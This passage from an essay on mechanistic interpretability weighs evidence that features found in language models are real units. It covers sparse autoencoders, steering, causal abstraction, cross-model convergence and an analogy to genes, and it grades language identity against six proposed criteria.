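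Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error as another explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues reply that the method added the error back, so simple loss of information can't explain the gap. They also note that the paper is inconsistent about which strength worked best for the SAE. Strengths are also hard to compare because adding 5 units across many latents can move the activation more or less than adding 5 units of one direction, depending on how the latents' directions overlap. A fairer test would use the same layer for both methods and match the size of the change.

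A high score also doesn't show that the plain direction is a single feature. The difference between average French and average German activations probably combines vocabulary, grammar and much else. A realist still has to ask what the direction consists of, even if it works well enough to satisfy an instrumentalist.

The benchmark also shows that a direction can be an excellent indicator of a property without being a good way to change it. From layer 14 onwards, linear classifiers identified the language of a text with more than 99% accuracy, but steering with the directions those classifiers had learned scored only 48.6.

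### Causal abstraction

A single intervention doesn't show how a feature fits into the rest of the computation. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing a network with a whole algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. A researcher proposes a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate variables, then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

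A common test case asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in a particular way. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One candidate algorithm first checks the left pair, then the right pair, and finally compares the two results. To test it, researchers use an interchange intervention:

1. They choose a base input in which both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. They choose a source input in which the left pair doesn't match.
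3. In the algorithm, they replace the base's result for the left pair with the source's. The results now differ, so the answer becomes no.
4. In the network, they replace the part of the activation that supposedly stores the left pair's result with its value on the source input, and leave the rest alone.
5. They check whether the network's answer also becomes no.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. DAS was designed to find the map by learning a rotation of the activation, after which a few of the new coordinates are supposed to hold the variable.

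A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
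- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The result is less surprising given its assumptions. Since every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complex map can act as a lookup table that assigns each activation whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into an activation. It can return one that produces the required answer, because at least one always exists. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performed.

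Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. For the name-predicting task, they tested an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. With a complex map, it matched Pythia language models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't perform the task. On the task with pairs, complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy on a random network. The theorem covers only networks that perform their task, so these experiments show that the problem extends beyond the theorem. However, one algorithm, which copied the first object before doing anything else, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map they tried, probably because none was powerful enough.

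An unrestricted map offers far more freedom than early geneticists had with fudge factors such as low penetrance, since it can absorb any result.

### What justifies a restricted map?

The obvious reply is to restrict the map so that it can fail, for example by requiring it to be linear. On the task with pairs, the accuracy of linear maps fell sharply in the network's third layer, whereas a complex map was almost perfectly accurate in every layer. In the largest Pythia model tested, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task during training, and came close to perfect only at the end. A match that appears only as the model learns the task is more informative than a match with a random network.

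But researchers need a reason to choose linear maps. They can't simply appeal to the linear representation hypothesis if they also want to use successful interventions as evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear results support the hypothesis, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

A better justification is that the next layer can read a linear variable in a single step. A complex map may need many steps of computation to extract a variable, and the network may not perform those steps. This is a good reason to limit how much computation the map does, but not to require every variable to be linear, since several later layers together could decode something more complicated.

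Language models provide some further support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. The circular arrangement of weekdays isn't an exception, because the circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out. However, researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, and small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information in clearly nonlinear ways.

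Requiring the maps to be linear doesn't solve every problem either. The dormant route in GPT-2 was a single direction, which is about the simplest linear map there is. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task by itself.

Testing on new cases may provide a justification that doesn't assume linearity. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. The map matched the algorithm almost perfectly on the familiar names but had low accuracy on the new ones. If it had captured how the model tracks the order of names, it should have worked for any names.

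## Comparing different models: do separate networks learn the same features?

An explanation that works on new inputs may still describe a peculiarity of one network, so researchers also compare networks from separate training runs. Two hypotheses predict similarities between them. The universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, holds that networks trained on similar tasks form similar features, connected by similar circuits. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", meaning a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur together.

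Universality concerns individual units, while the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis concerns geometry, meaning which inputs a network places close together. Two networks can match in one respect and not the other. Suppose both represent redness and cubeness as directions at right angles, but the first stores redness at strength 1 and cubeness at strength 2, and the second does the reverse. The features match perfectly, since each is active on the same pictures in both networks. But the red cube's nearest neighbour is the blue cube in the first network and the red egg in the second. Two networks with identical distances between inputs could also compute with different features, because rotating the axes doesn't change any distance. One network might have separate features for colour and shape, while the other has features for two mixtures of them.

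### Matching latents between models

Two models have separate activation spaces, so researchers can't compare their directions entry by entry. They can compare when latents are active. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model of similar size, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention:

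1. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models.
2. They ran a million tokens of web text through both and recorded each latent's strength on each token.
3. For each Pythia latent, they calculated its correlation with every Mamba latent and kept the highest.

The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means that two latents rise and fall together exactly. The average was 0.76 for a second Pythia model with a different random seed, and 0.81 for a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity.

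If two networks' latents were active at unrelated times, this method would give a figure close to zero. Choosing the best match from about 590,000 Mamba latents raises the figure slightly, to roughly √(2 ln 590,000 / 1,000,000), or 0.005, for latents that are often active. Rare latents can match better by chance. For example, two latents that are each active on ten tokens, with one token in common, have a correlation of about 0.1.

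However, networks that read the same text are always related in this sense. The results of Heap and colleagues suggest that even two untrained networks could have latents for "the" with a correlation near 1. More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a match above 0.95 in Mamba, but these were mostly simple latents for single words, prefixes or punctuation marks. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Those looser matches are probably better evidence that the two models learned something in common.

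Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched latents are also arranged similarly. They paired latents by correlation, then compared the two sets of decoder directions with a score that ignores rotation. The score was 0.70 for middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter score, which compares the distances between latents, was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. Both scores cover only the 10% to 30% or so of pairs that remained after the researchers removed punctuation latents, pairs with no top token in common and latents that shared a partner. The two models also share more than their data, since Google trained both to imitate the predictions of a larger model.

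*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. The models have about a billion parameters each and come from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and its own direction for every latent, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Most latents were active about equally often in all four models, so the dictionary didn't achieve this by reserving a quarter of its latents for each model.

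Training encouraged this agreement by rewarding latents from one model for reconstructing the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues checked that the encoders still activated largely the same latents when each ran alone. This is good evidence that the four models hold much of the same information about a text, but weaker evidence that they divide it into the same units, since a dictionary of text properties might fit all four even if each model computes with other units. Training a shared dictionary on untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

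### Do image and text models agree?

Huh and colleagues compared the geometry of vision and language models with a nearest-neighbour score. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten pictures that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common. For n pictures and lists of length k, two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 here.

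Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also had representations more similar to one another. But the highest similarity score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

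Other scores are much higher for unrelated networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs, and for random activations with d dimensions and n inputs it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for networks 1,024 dimensions wide and 0.8 for networks 4,096 wide. Real activations are less random, so their baseline is lower, but larger models can still appear more alike just because they are wider. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, so having more pairs to choose from can raise the score by chance.

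Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture. They repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, on many shuffled versions and set a threshold τ at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original score s is below τ, so a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on overall geometry.

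The negative half of that conclusion is less secure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, because the chance level of that maximum grows with model size. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

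Agreement on neighbours also depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because it is the only other car. In a larger one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, which is under one in a million for the larger collection, but the two models agree on very few close neighbours. When the researchers let k grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable.

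Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection with a fixed k tests finer distinctions, so at least part of the drop comes from the change of scale. But scale alone doesn't explain why pairs of models with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Longer captions didn't close the gap either, because the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Image and text models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend when ability is measured by reasoning tests.

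*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations between inputs from the distances between them. Two networks can both place a dog closer to a wolf than to a car but differ in how much closer. The paper reports large-scale agreement between models in the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the links that image and text models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the agreement on nearest neighbours.

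### When features form during training

If separate networks share an organisation, it should also develop similarly in each of them. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a tiny transformer with two layers and 16 attention heads through about 50,000 training steps. For each head and each predicted token, they measured whether small changes to the head's weights that harm the model overall also harm that prediction. This gives each token 16 numbers, and tokens with similar numbers depend on the heads in similar ways.

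Up to training step 900, different kinds of token were largely mixed together. Word beginnings and word endings then separated quickly, mostly by step 9,000. The circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence such as "the cat … the cat", had formed by step 17,500. The researchers also found a previously unnoticed group of spacing tokens. Three more models, with different starting weights and data order, developed a very similar overall arrangement. However, the differences between kinds of token were a small part of the total pattern, because a single axis still accounted for 95% of the variation at the end of training.

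In the main model, the induction heads are two heads in the second layer. Swapping the weights of two heads in a layer leaves the output unchanged, so another training run could produce induction in different heads. A different architecture can even use a different kind of component. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba found closely analogous induction circuits in both, but Mamba often stores information about one token at the position of the next, using a local convolution that ordinary transformers lack. A claim about the steps of induction may therefore apply to another model, though a claim that "head 6 performs induction" is unlikely to.

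Networks that behave similarly can still differ internally, though. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of small networks trained to classify handwritten digits, with different training histories. In one version, their accuracies ended about 0.1 percentage points apart, but their representations still differed. In the main experiment, this difference was no smaller after 50,000 updates than after 10,000, although only five pairs trained for that long. Because their task was narrow, these networks may have had more freedom to differ than a large language model does.

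### A shared reality or shared records?

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred near each other. Under ideal conditions, such a network gives observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

up to a constant. If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes, and together in 4%, the similarity is log 4, or about 1.39. If every scene also has exactly one photograph and one description, an image model and a text model will see the same frequencies and learn the same similarities.

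Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs and descriptions don't correspond one to one. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech," which an image could hardly convey. They suggest that agreement will be limited by how much information the two kinds of data share.

Another problem is that the probabilities in the formula are frequencies in the training data. Newspapers mention murder far out of proportion to its share of deaths, so models trained on newspapers could agree closely and all misrepresent the world. Models trained on similar fiction will probably all have a feature for dragons. Image models are affected too, because people choose what to photograph.

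Experiments confirm that sharing training data makes models' representations more similar. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied how much training data two models shared while holding dataset size, task and architecture constant. CKA rose steadily with the overlap. This doesn't show that shared data explains all the agreement. But even two datasets with no document in common could reflect the same human interests, so a better test of the Platonic hypothesis would compare models trained on human records with models trained on measurements that people hadn't selected because they found them interesting.

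*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and suggests more modestly that models learn the structure that generates their observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

Whether features are real units doesn't depend on whether separate networks learn the same ones. A feature found in only one model could be just as real in that model. A dragon feature could be a unit that every model computes with, even though there are no dragons. Agreement between models mainly helps to rule out that a feature is an accident of a single training run.

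### What common descent does for genes

Biologists match genes across species by comparing DNA sequences to find the closest counterpart, much as interpretability researchers match features across models by finding the most strongly correlated latent. The fruit fly gene *eyeless* and the mouse gene *Pax6* are counterparts, and both are needed for normal eyes. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse gene in parts of a fly that don't normally form eyes, and extra eyes grew there. They were fly eyes, so the mouse gene had started a process that the fly's own genes completed.

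This match exists because both species inherited the gene from a common ancestor. A chatbot similarly inherits most of its weights from the base model that its developers fine-tuned, so finding the same feature in both doesn't show that they learned it independently. Networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor.

Convergent evolution is a closer parallel for separate networks that learn the same features. In 1997, Liangbiao Chen, Arthur DeVries and Chi-Hing Cheng showed that Antarctic notothenioid fish and Arctic cod had separately evolved nearly identical antifreeze proteins. The genes differ in details that don't affect the protein's function, such as which of several equivalent codons they use. Freezing water put similar pressure on both groups of fish. For networks, the pressure comes from the training data and the objective. Unlike freezing water, text already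 contains categories that people have defined and named, so a language model can pick up "mammal" from its data without working out the category from animals.

The parallel is a reason to look at incidental details too. If two models share mistakes or oddities that don't help them predict text, these more likely come from a common source than from both models solving the same problem in the same way.

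Because matched genes share a common descent, biologists can also expect some of what they learn about a fly gene to hold for its mouse counterpart. Researchers can test whether what they learn about a feature in one model similarly holds for its match in another. Ognev and colleagues wrote a single description for each shared latent and scored it separately in each model. Among latents with clear descriptions, the shared descriptions scored about as well as those written for each model's own SAE.

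## Criteria for calling a feature real

A description that works in four models, a latent that recurs across random seeds and a direction that steers the output are evidence for different claims. Researchers need criteria that connect each kind of evidence to the claim it supports. The history of the gene suggests six, though applying them to neural network features is an inference.

1. Methods that do not share assumptions can reach the unit.
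2. Its description predicts new cases, including near misses.
3. It has effects by routes that the unmodified model uses.
4. Those effects are specific.
5. Researchers state the function and the level at which it counts as one unit.
6. Researchers measure what the description leaves out.

### Finding and describing the unit

Geneticists mapped the order of fruit fly genes through breeding experiments, and the bands on the flies' giant chromosomes gave them a second way to check that order. The bands could have contradicted the maps because geneticists could see them under a microscope without counting offspring.

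A researcher could look for a feature in the same layer using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the difference between the average activations of two labelled sets of texts, and a method that divides up the weights. These methods are only partly independent, since weight methods, like SAEs, are designed to find explanations with few active parts. A second SAE with a new seed is much less independent, because it is trained on the same objective as the first. Agreement between different methods is evidence that the information is present and not a product of one tool. A canonical decomposition requires such agreement too, since every sound method is supposed to find it.

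Two of Johannsen's beans could be equally large even though only one would pass on its size. A feature's description likewise has to distinguish true examples from near misses. To test a latent labelled "French", one researcher could settle on the label beforehand, and another could write French texts along with near misses in Catalan, Haitian Creole, and English full of French loanwords.

Tests of a latent's label should count both the texts with the concept that fail to activate the latent and the texts without it that do. When a concept is rare, false activations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a latent is active on 95% of French texts and 1% of others. If 100 of 10,000 texts are French, the latent is active on 95 French texts and 99 others, so just over half of the texts that activate it are not French. Passing such tests is evidence that the label is accurate, but not that the model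 uses the information.

### Testing the effects

When Gehring's laboratory activated a mouse gene in other parts of a fly's body, an eye grew there. The experiment showed that the gene could start eye growth, but in places where flies don't normally grow eyes. The work on Mendel's wrinkled peas is a better model for finding how a gene normally produces its effect. Biologists took an existing difference between two kinds of pea and traced it from the DNA to an enzyme, then to starch, sugar and water.

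A researcher could test a feature's route in a similar way:

1. Run the model on a French text and its English translation, and record how the feature and the later components differ.
2. Patch only the feature, by the amount it differed naturally.
3. Check that the later components change as they did between the two texts.
4. Hold those components fixed, patch again, and see how much of the effect disappears.

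In an invented example, switching from the French text to the English one raises the log odds of an English next word by 6. Patching the feature raises them by 4, but only by 1 when the researcher holds the later components fixed, so about three-quarters of the patch's effect depends on those components. If they also change between the two natural texts, the patch is much less likely to be acting through a pathway that is normally inactive. This combination of results is the best support for the claim that the model uses the information.

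Specificity matters because damaging almost any part of a system has some effect. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum irradiated bread mould and looked for strains that could no longer grow on a minimal medium. One strain grew again when they added vitamin B6. They could learn much more about the damaged gene from that result than from slow growth alone.

Researchers can test whether an edit has specific effects by comparing it with random edits of the same size and measuring outcomes that should stay the same. They can also test two features against each other. If removing the French latent harms French but not Spanish, French may just be easier to disrupt, but that explanation fails if removing the Spanish latent harms Spanish but not French. Specific effects support both the claim that the model uses the feature and the feature's label, since a "French" direction whose removal harms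 Spanish equally probably represents something broader.

### Stating the unit and measuring the remainder

Benzer found that the unit of function contains many units of mutation and recombination, so the number of genes depends on which unit is counted. Counting features among SAE latents raises the same problem. The sharded latents for "the" and for possessives are active on different inputs but have the same effect, so they are two features if counted by input and one if counted by effect.

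A researcher could write the rule for counting features before looking at the latents. For example, two latents might count as one feature if swapping them, at matched strengths, changes the next-token probabilities by less than a set amount. Another group could then apply the rule to a new dictionary and see whether the counts agree. The claim of a canonical decomposition has no definite meaning without such a rule, although stating one doesn't show that the features are real.

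ENCODE's pilot study is the best example of how to measure what is still unexplained, because biologists could compare species to estimate how much DNA is preserved by selection for reasons nobody yet knows.

For an SAE, a common measure is the share of the model's prediction loss that the dictionary recovers:

share recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, and L₀ is its loss when the researcher removes the activations. If these are 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the dictionary recovers 90%. Even so, the loss rises by 0.5, which means that the model typically gives the correct token only about 61% (e^−0.5) of its former probability. Researchers should therefore report the loss itself as well as the percentage.

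The same question applies to a single feature. In the invented French example, the patch accounts for 4 of the 6 units, and something else accounts for the other 2. A small remainder supports the claim that the decomposition is complete, as a canonical decomposition must be. Any remainder limits how much of the model's behaviour can be attributed to its use of the feature.

### Features known by effect and by structure

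Moss distinguishes Gene-P, identified by its effect, from Gene-D, identified by its sequence. Features could be divided in a similar way. A refusal feature identified by its effect is any internal change that makes the model refuse, just as any of more than a thousand mutations can be called "the gene for cystic fibrosis". A feature identified by its structure is a specific direction in a specific layer, regardless of its effect on the model's behavior.

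Knowing only that an edit causes refusals lets a researcher predict behaviour, but not identify which weights read the edited direction. A researcher who knows the direction can find those weights and calculate its overlap with other directions, but can't tell from this alone what the direction represents. Distinguishing a feature's effect from its direction is useful because two laboratories may both report "the refusal feature" and both be right, even though they found different directions.

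But features need a third category, because researchers usually identify latents by the texts that activate them. In Bal's small network, some latents could strongly steer a feature but were never active when that feature was present. They would count as that feature if judged by their effects, but not if judged by when they are active.

Structural criteria are also weaker for features than for genes. A protein-coding sequence has start and stop signals, and biologists can translate it with a code that almost all organisms share. By contrast, every direction in a neural network layer is equally well defined, including the many that have no useful role, and nobody has a general code for translating directions into meanings.

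### The limits of the comparison

Interpretability researchers have some large advantages over early geneticists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that observations of neural networks are exact and experiments on them are perfectly reproducible. Researchers can run a model twice on the same prompt, change one number in the second run, and attribute any difference to that number. A geneticist comparing mutant flies with normal ones has to average over animals that also differ in other ways. The criteria for natural routes and specific effects should therefore be easier to meet with networks than they were with genes.

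The main disadvantage of features, compared with genes, is that they have no equivalent to the chemical identification of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty studied an extract that could turn harmless bacteria into a dangerous strain. Enzymes that break down protein or RNA left the extract active, while an enzyme that destroys DNA stopped it from working. Because they used chemistry rather than breeding experiments, their result was independent of the theory that had proposed genes. An SAE, however, is built to return sparse latents and does so even for an untrained network, so finding them is poor evidence that the model itself is organised that way.

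Researchers still lack a second way to pick out features within a network's weights and activations, like the one that start signals and codons later gave biologists for genes. The weights could be called the network's DNA, and researchers have had them from the start. Nobody doubts that features would have to depend on the weights and activations, but having this material does not show how to divide it into units. The lack of a second method matters less for counting features, because the complete DNA sequence did not settle the number of genes either.

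Comparing features with genes also favours realism, because the gene was a success. A useful set of criteria should also rule out proposed units that failed, such as phlogiston. The requirement for new predictions rules it out. According to phlogiston theory, a burning metal loses a substance, so it should usually become lighter, but metals gain weight when they burn. This one check doesn't validate all six criteria, but it shows that they don't simply describe how genes succeeded.

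### The search for a network's joints

Many interpretability researchers hope to find a network's true units, which Lee Sharkey and colleagues call "carving neural networks at their joints". Peng and colleagues give this position its best recent evidence. Under their theory, an SAE that is too small to hold every feature should learn the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones. Three predictions follow:

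- Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- A broad feature that disappears when it splits should return in a large enough SAE, alongside the narrower ones.

Researchers tested SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. When SAEs were trained on five different collections of text, any two of them shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis (PCA), the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. In groups of related features for word prefixes, places and species, some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew and then returned at larger sizes.

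The returning features are particularly good evidence because the usual account of splitting doesn't predict them. But every SAE in the comparison assumed sparsity, so the results don't meet the criterion of independent methods. They also don't show whether a model uses the features that recur.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that each successful network has a unique ideal explanation, using the no-miracles argument twice. First, a network that predicts new data well probably contains structure that corresponds to the world. Second, a researcher's explanation that predicts the network's activations at every layer probably matches that structure. Matching every layer is a much stricter standard than matching the output, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations of their small XOR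 network whose intermediate steps matched the activations of the neurons involved. The argument therefore supports the claim that features are real better than the claim that there is only one correct list of them.

### Pluralists and instrumentalists

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different research aims to favour different decompositions. The gene counts are a good precedent, because someone cataloguing proteins and someone tracing an inherited disease can reasonably divide the same DNA differently.

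Under pluralism, two decompositions can both be correct if they predict the same result for every edit and differ only in how they group the parts. If they predict different results for the same edit, at least one is wrong. A pluralist can therefore accept the criteria for prediction, natural routes and specific effects. Because more than one grouping can be correct, a pluralist also has a particular reason to want the unit stated.

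An instrumentalist requires only that a latent be useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism fails. For example, the LangSAE system removes language identity from text embeddings so that a search can match documents by meaning across languages. Its users need better search results, whether or not the embedding model used the parts that LangSAE removes.

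The history of the gene shows both the appeal and the drawbacks of instrumentalism. Geneticists could use Johannsen's word and map chromosomes without knowing what genes were or committing to a theory of them. But Bellazzi notes that Muller, unlike most of his colleagues, treated genes as material units, a view that encouraged the search for their molecular basis. An instrumentalist also has less reason to expect a tool to work under new conditions, because whether it does depends on why it worked before.

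### Real groups, conventional latents

A middle position holds that some subspaces or groups of latents are real, while the individual latents within them are conventional. It resembles the hybrid view of natural kinds that Bellazzi describes, in which some scientific categories match real divisions and others are conventions. Two findings fit this position. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different SAEs occupy much the same space, and no single latent captures the circular representation of weekdays.

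Researchers could test this position by rotating the activations within a proposed group and measuring how the network's later layers respond. Suppose that two coordinates, a and b, describe a point in a plane, and a later layer computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). Rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the output from 1 to about 1.41. The choice of axes affects what that layer computes, so there is a reason to prefer these axes. If the layer instead computes a² + b², the output is 1 before and after the rotation, and any pair of axes at right angles would do equally well.

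The middle position is probably right about some groups of latents but too general as a claim about all latents. About half the latents in GPT-2 recurred in almost every SAE, which would be surprising if their directions were arbitrary. Genetics also differs in which part is conventional. Biologists agree on the individual DNA letters but disagree about how to group them, whereas interpretability researchers may agree on a group of latents but disagree about its members.

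### Grading language identity

Language identity (which language a text is in) is a good feature to grade because researchers have studied it in many ways. The claim is that a language model represents a text's language and uses that representation to choose the language of its output.

Independent methods provide strong evidence that models represent which language a text is in, and moderate evidence that a particular unit represents it. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) ranked SAE latents by their average strength in one language minus their average in nine others. According to *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), two groups in 2024 changed the output language by switching small sets of neurons on or off, mostly in the first and last layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used PCA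 on 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and chose, from 150 axes, the one that best separated the two languages. The neuron and PCA methods don't share the SAE's sparsity assumption, but all of the methods used texts sorted by language. The studies also used different models, so their agreement doesn't show that the methods would find the same directions in one model.

There is moderate evidence that the latents predict new cases. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate sentences that ended in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. The Spanish latent was more active on a French or Korean noun after Spanish words than on the same noun alone, so it responds to context as well as vocabulary. The test used only five sentences per language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that language-specific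 latents can also serve as a language classifier.

The labels are less accurate on near misses. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so "French" is too narrow a label for it. The ranking can also favour latents that are less specific to a language. A latent with a strength of 50 in French and 40 elsewhere would score 10 and rank above one with a strength of 8 in French and 0 elsewhere. Some latents may also respond to a writing system instead of a language, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the same content in different scripts.

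The evidence for a natural route is also moderate. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages. They trained a second network to predict the output of each feed-forward layer (the layers of ordinary neurons) from sparse features in that layer and earlier ones. They traced language identity from the input words and early features to a few late features, some of which were active on more than half the tokens in their language. When they removed one language's late features and added another's, at strengths taken from translated prompts, words in the new language ranked much higher in the model's predictions. Getting the correct word usually took further changes or a search for the right strength.

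Srivastav's results are harder to interpret as evidence of how a model normally controls its output language. Steering Qwen 3.5-2B, a 24-layer model, from English to Chinese worked well in layers 17 to 23, but one of the best settings moved the activation by three times the average distance between the two languages. Removing the language axis from early or middle layers had no effect on Chinese output. Removing it from the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to about 18%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. The model may carry the information along several routes until the end, or steering may work by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

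The feature does best on specificity, at least in Qwen. After steering at layer 18, 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% after random changes of the same size. English and Spanish gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on changing scripts. Deng and colleagues found that removing two latents for a language harmed predictions in that language much more than in others. The effects were less specific in Llama-3.2-1B, where random changes to late layers also shifted the language somewhat.

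It is less clear that steering preserves the content. In one of Srivastav's examples, steering turned a Spanish refusal into an English refusal, as intended. In another, the unsteered answer identified the doctor in the prompt, but the steered Spanish answer began with a misspelled word and asked what the user's question was about.

Researchers have said less about what counts as one unit, so the grade is weak. Depending on the study, language identity is a latent, a pair of latents, a set of neurons, a group of late features or an axis between two languages. Even the axis works in different layers for different language pairs. In some layers, removing two French latents together harmed French by more than the sum of their separate effects. This could mean they work together as one unit, or that each can partly replace the other, like duplicate genes in yeast. Recognising the language of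 a prompt and choosing the language of an answer are also different functions, which could involve different mechanisms.

The grade for measuring the remainder is also weak. Harrasse and colleagues report part of the remainder, since their diagrams keep only enough features to account for 80% of the effect on the output. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully tested how their results depend on random seeds. A useful next step for Srivastav's axis would be to remove it and train a classifier on what is left. If the classifier still recognised the language, the axis would be only part of the representation.

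The evidence table in Lamsiyah and colleagues' October 2026 survey provides a check on these grades. It classifies evidence as weak, moderate or stronger for four kinds of claim. The last column applies that scale to language identity.

| Claim | What stronger evidence requires | Language identity |
|---|---|---|
| The description is right | Near misses and counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones | Moderate: context tests succeed, but French and Spanish share a latent |
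| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | Tests on new kinds of data, fair comparisons and checks for confounding | Moderate: classifiers are highly accurate, but script may explain part of this |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Controlled changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes | Moderate: edits change the language, but other routes remain possible |
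| The feature can control a task | Matched comparisons, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence | Moderate to stronger: a comparison covers 32 languages, but the methods used different layers |

The table supports the moderate grades for description and natural routes. It has no row for the criteria on which the feature scored lowest, stating the unit and measuring the remainder, because it covers particular claims about features and not whether those features form a complete list. A study could therefore meet the table's highest standard in every row without settling whether language identity is one feature or several dozen.

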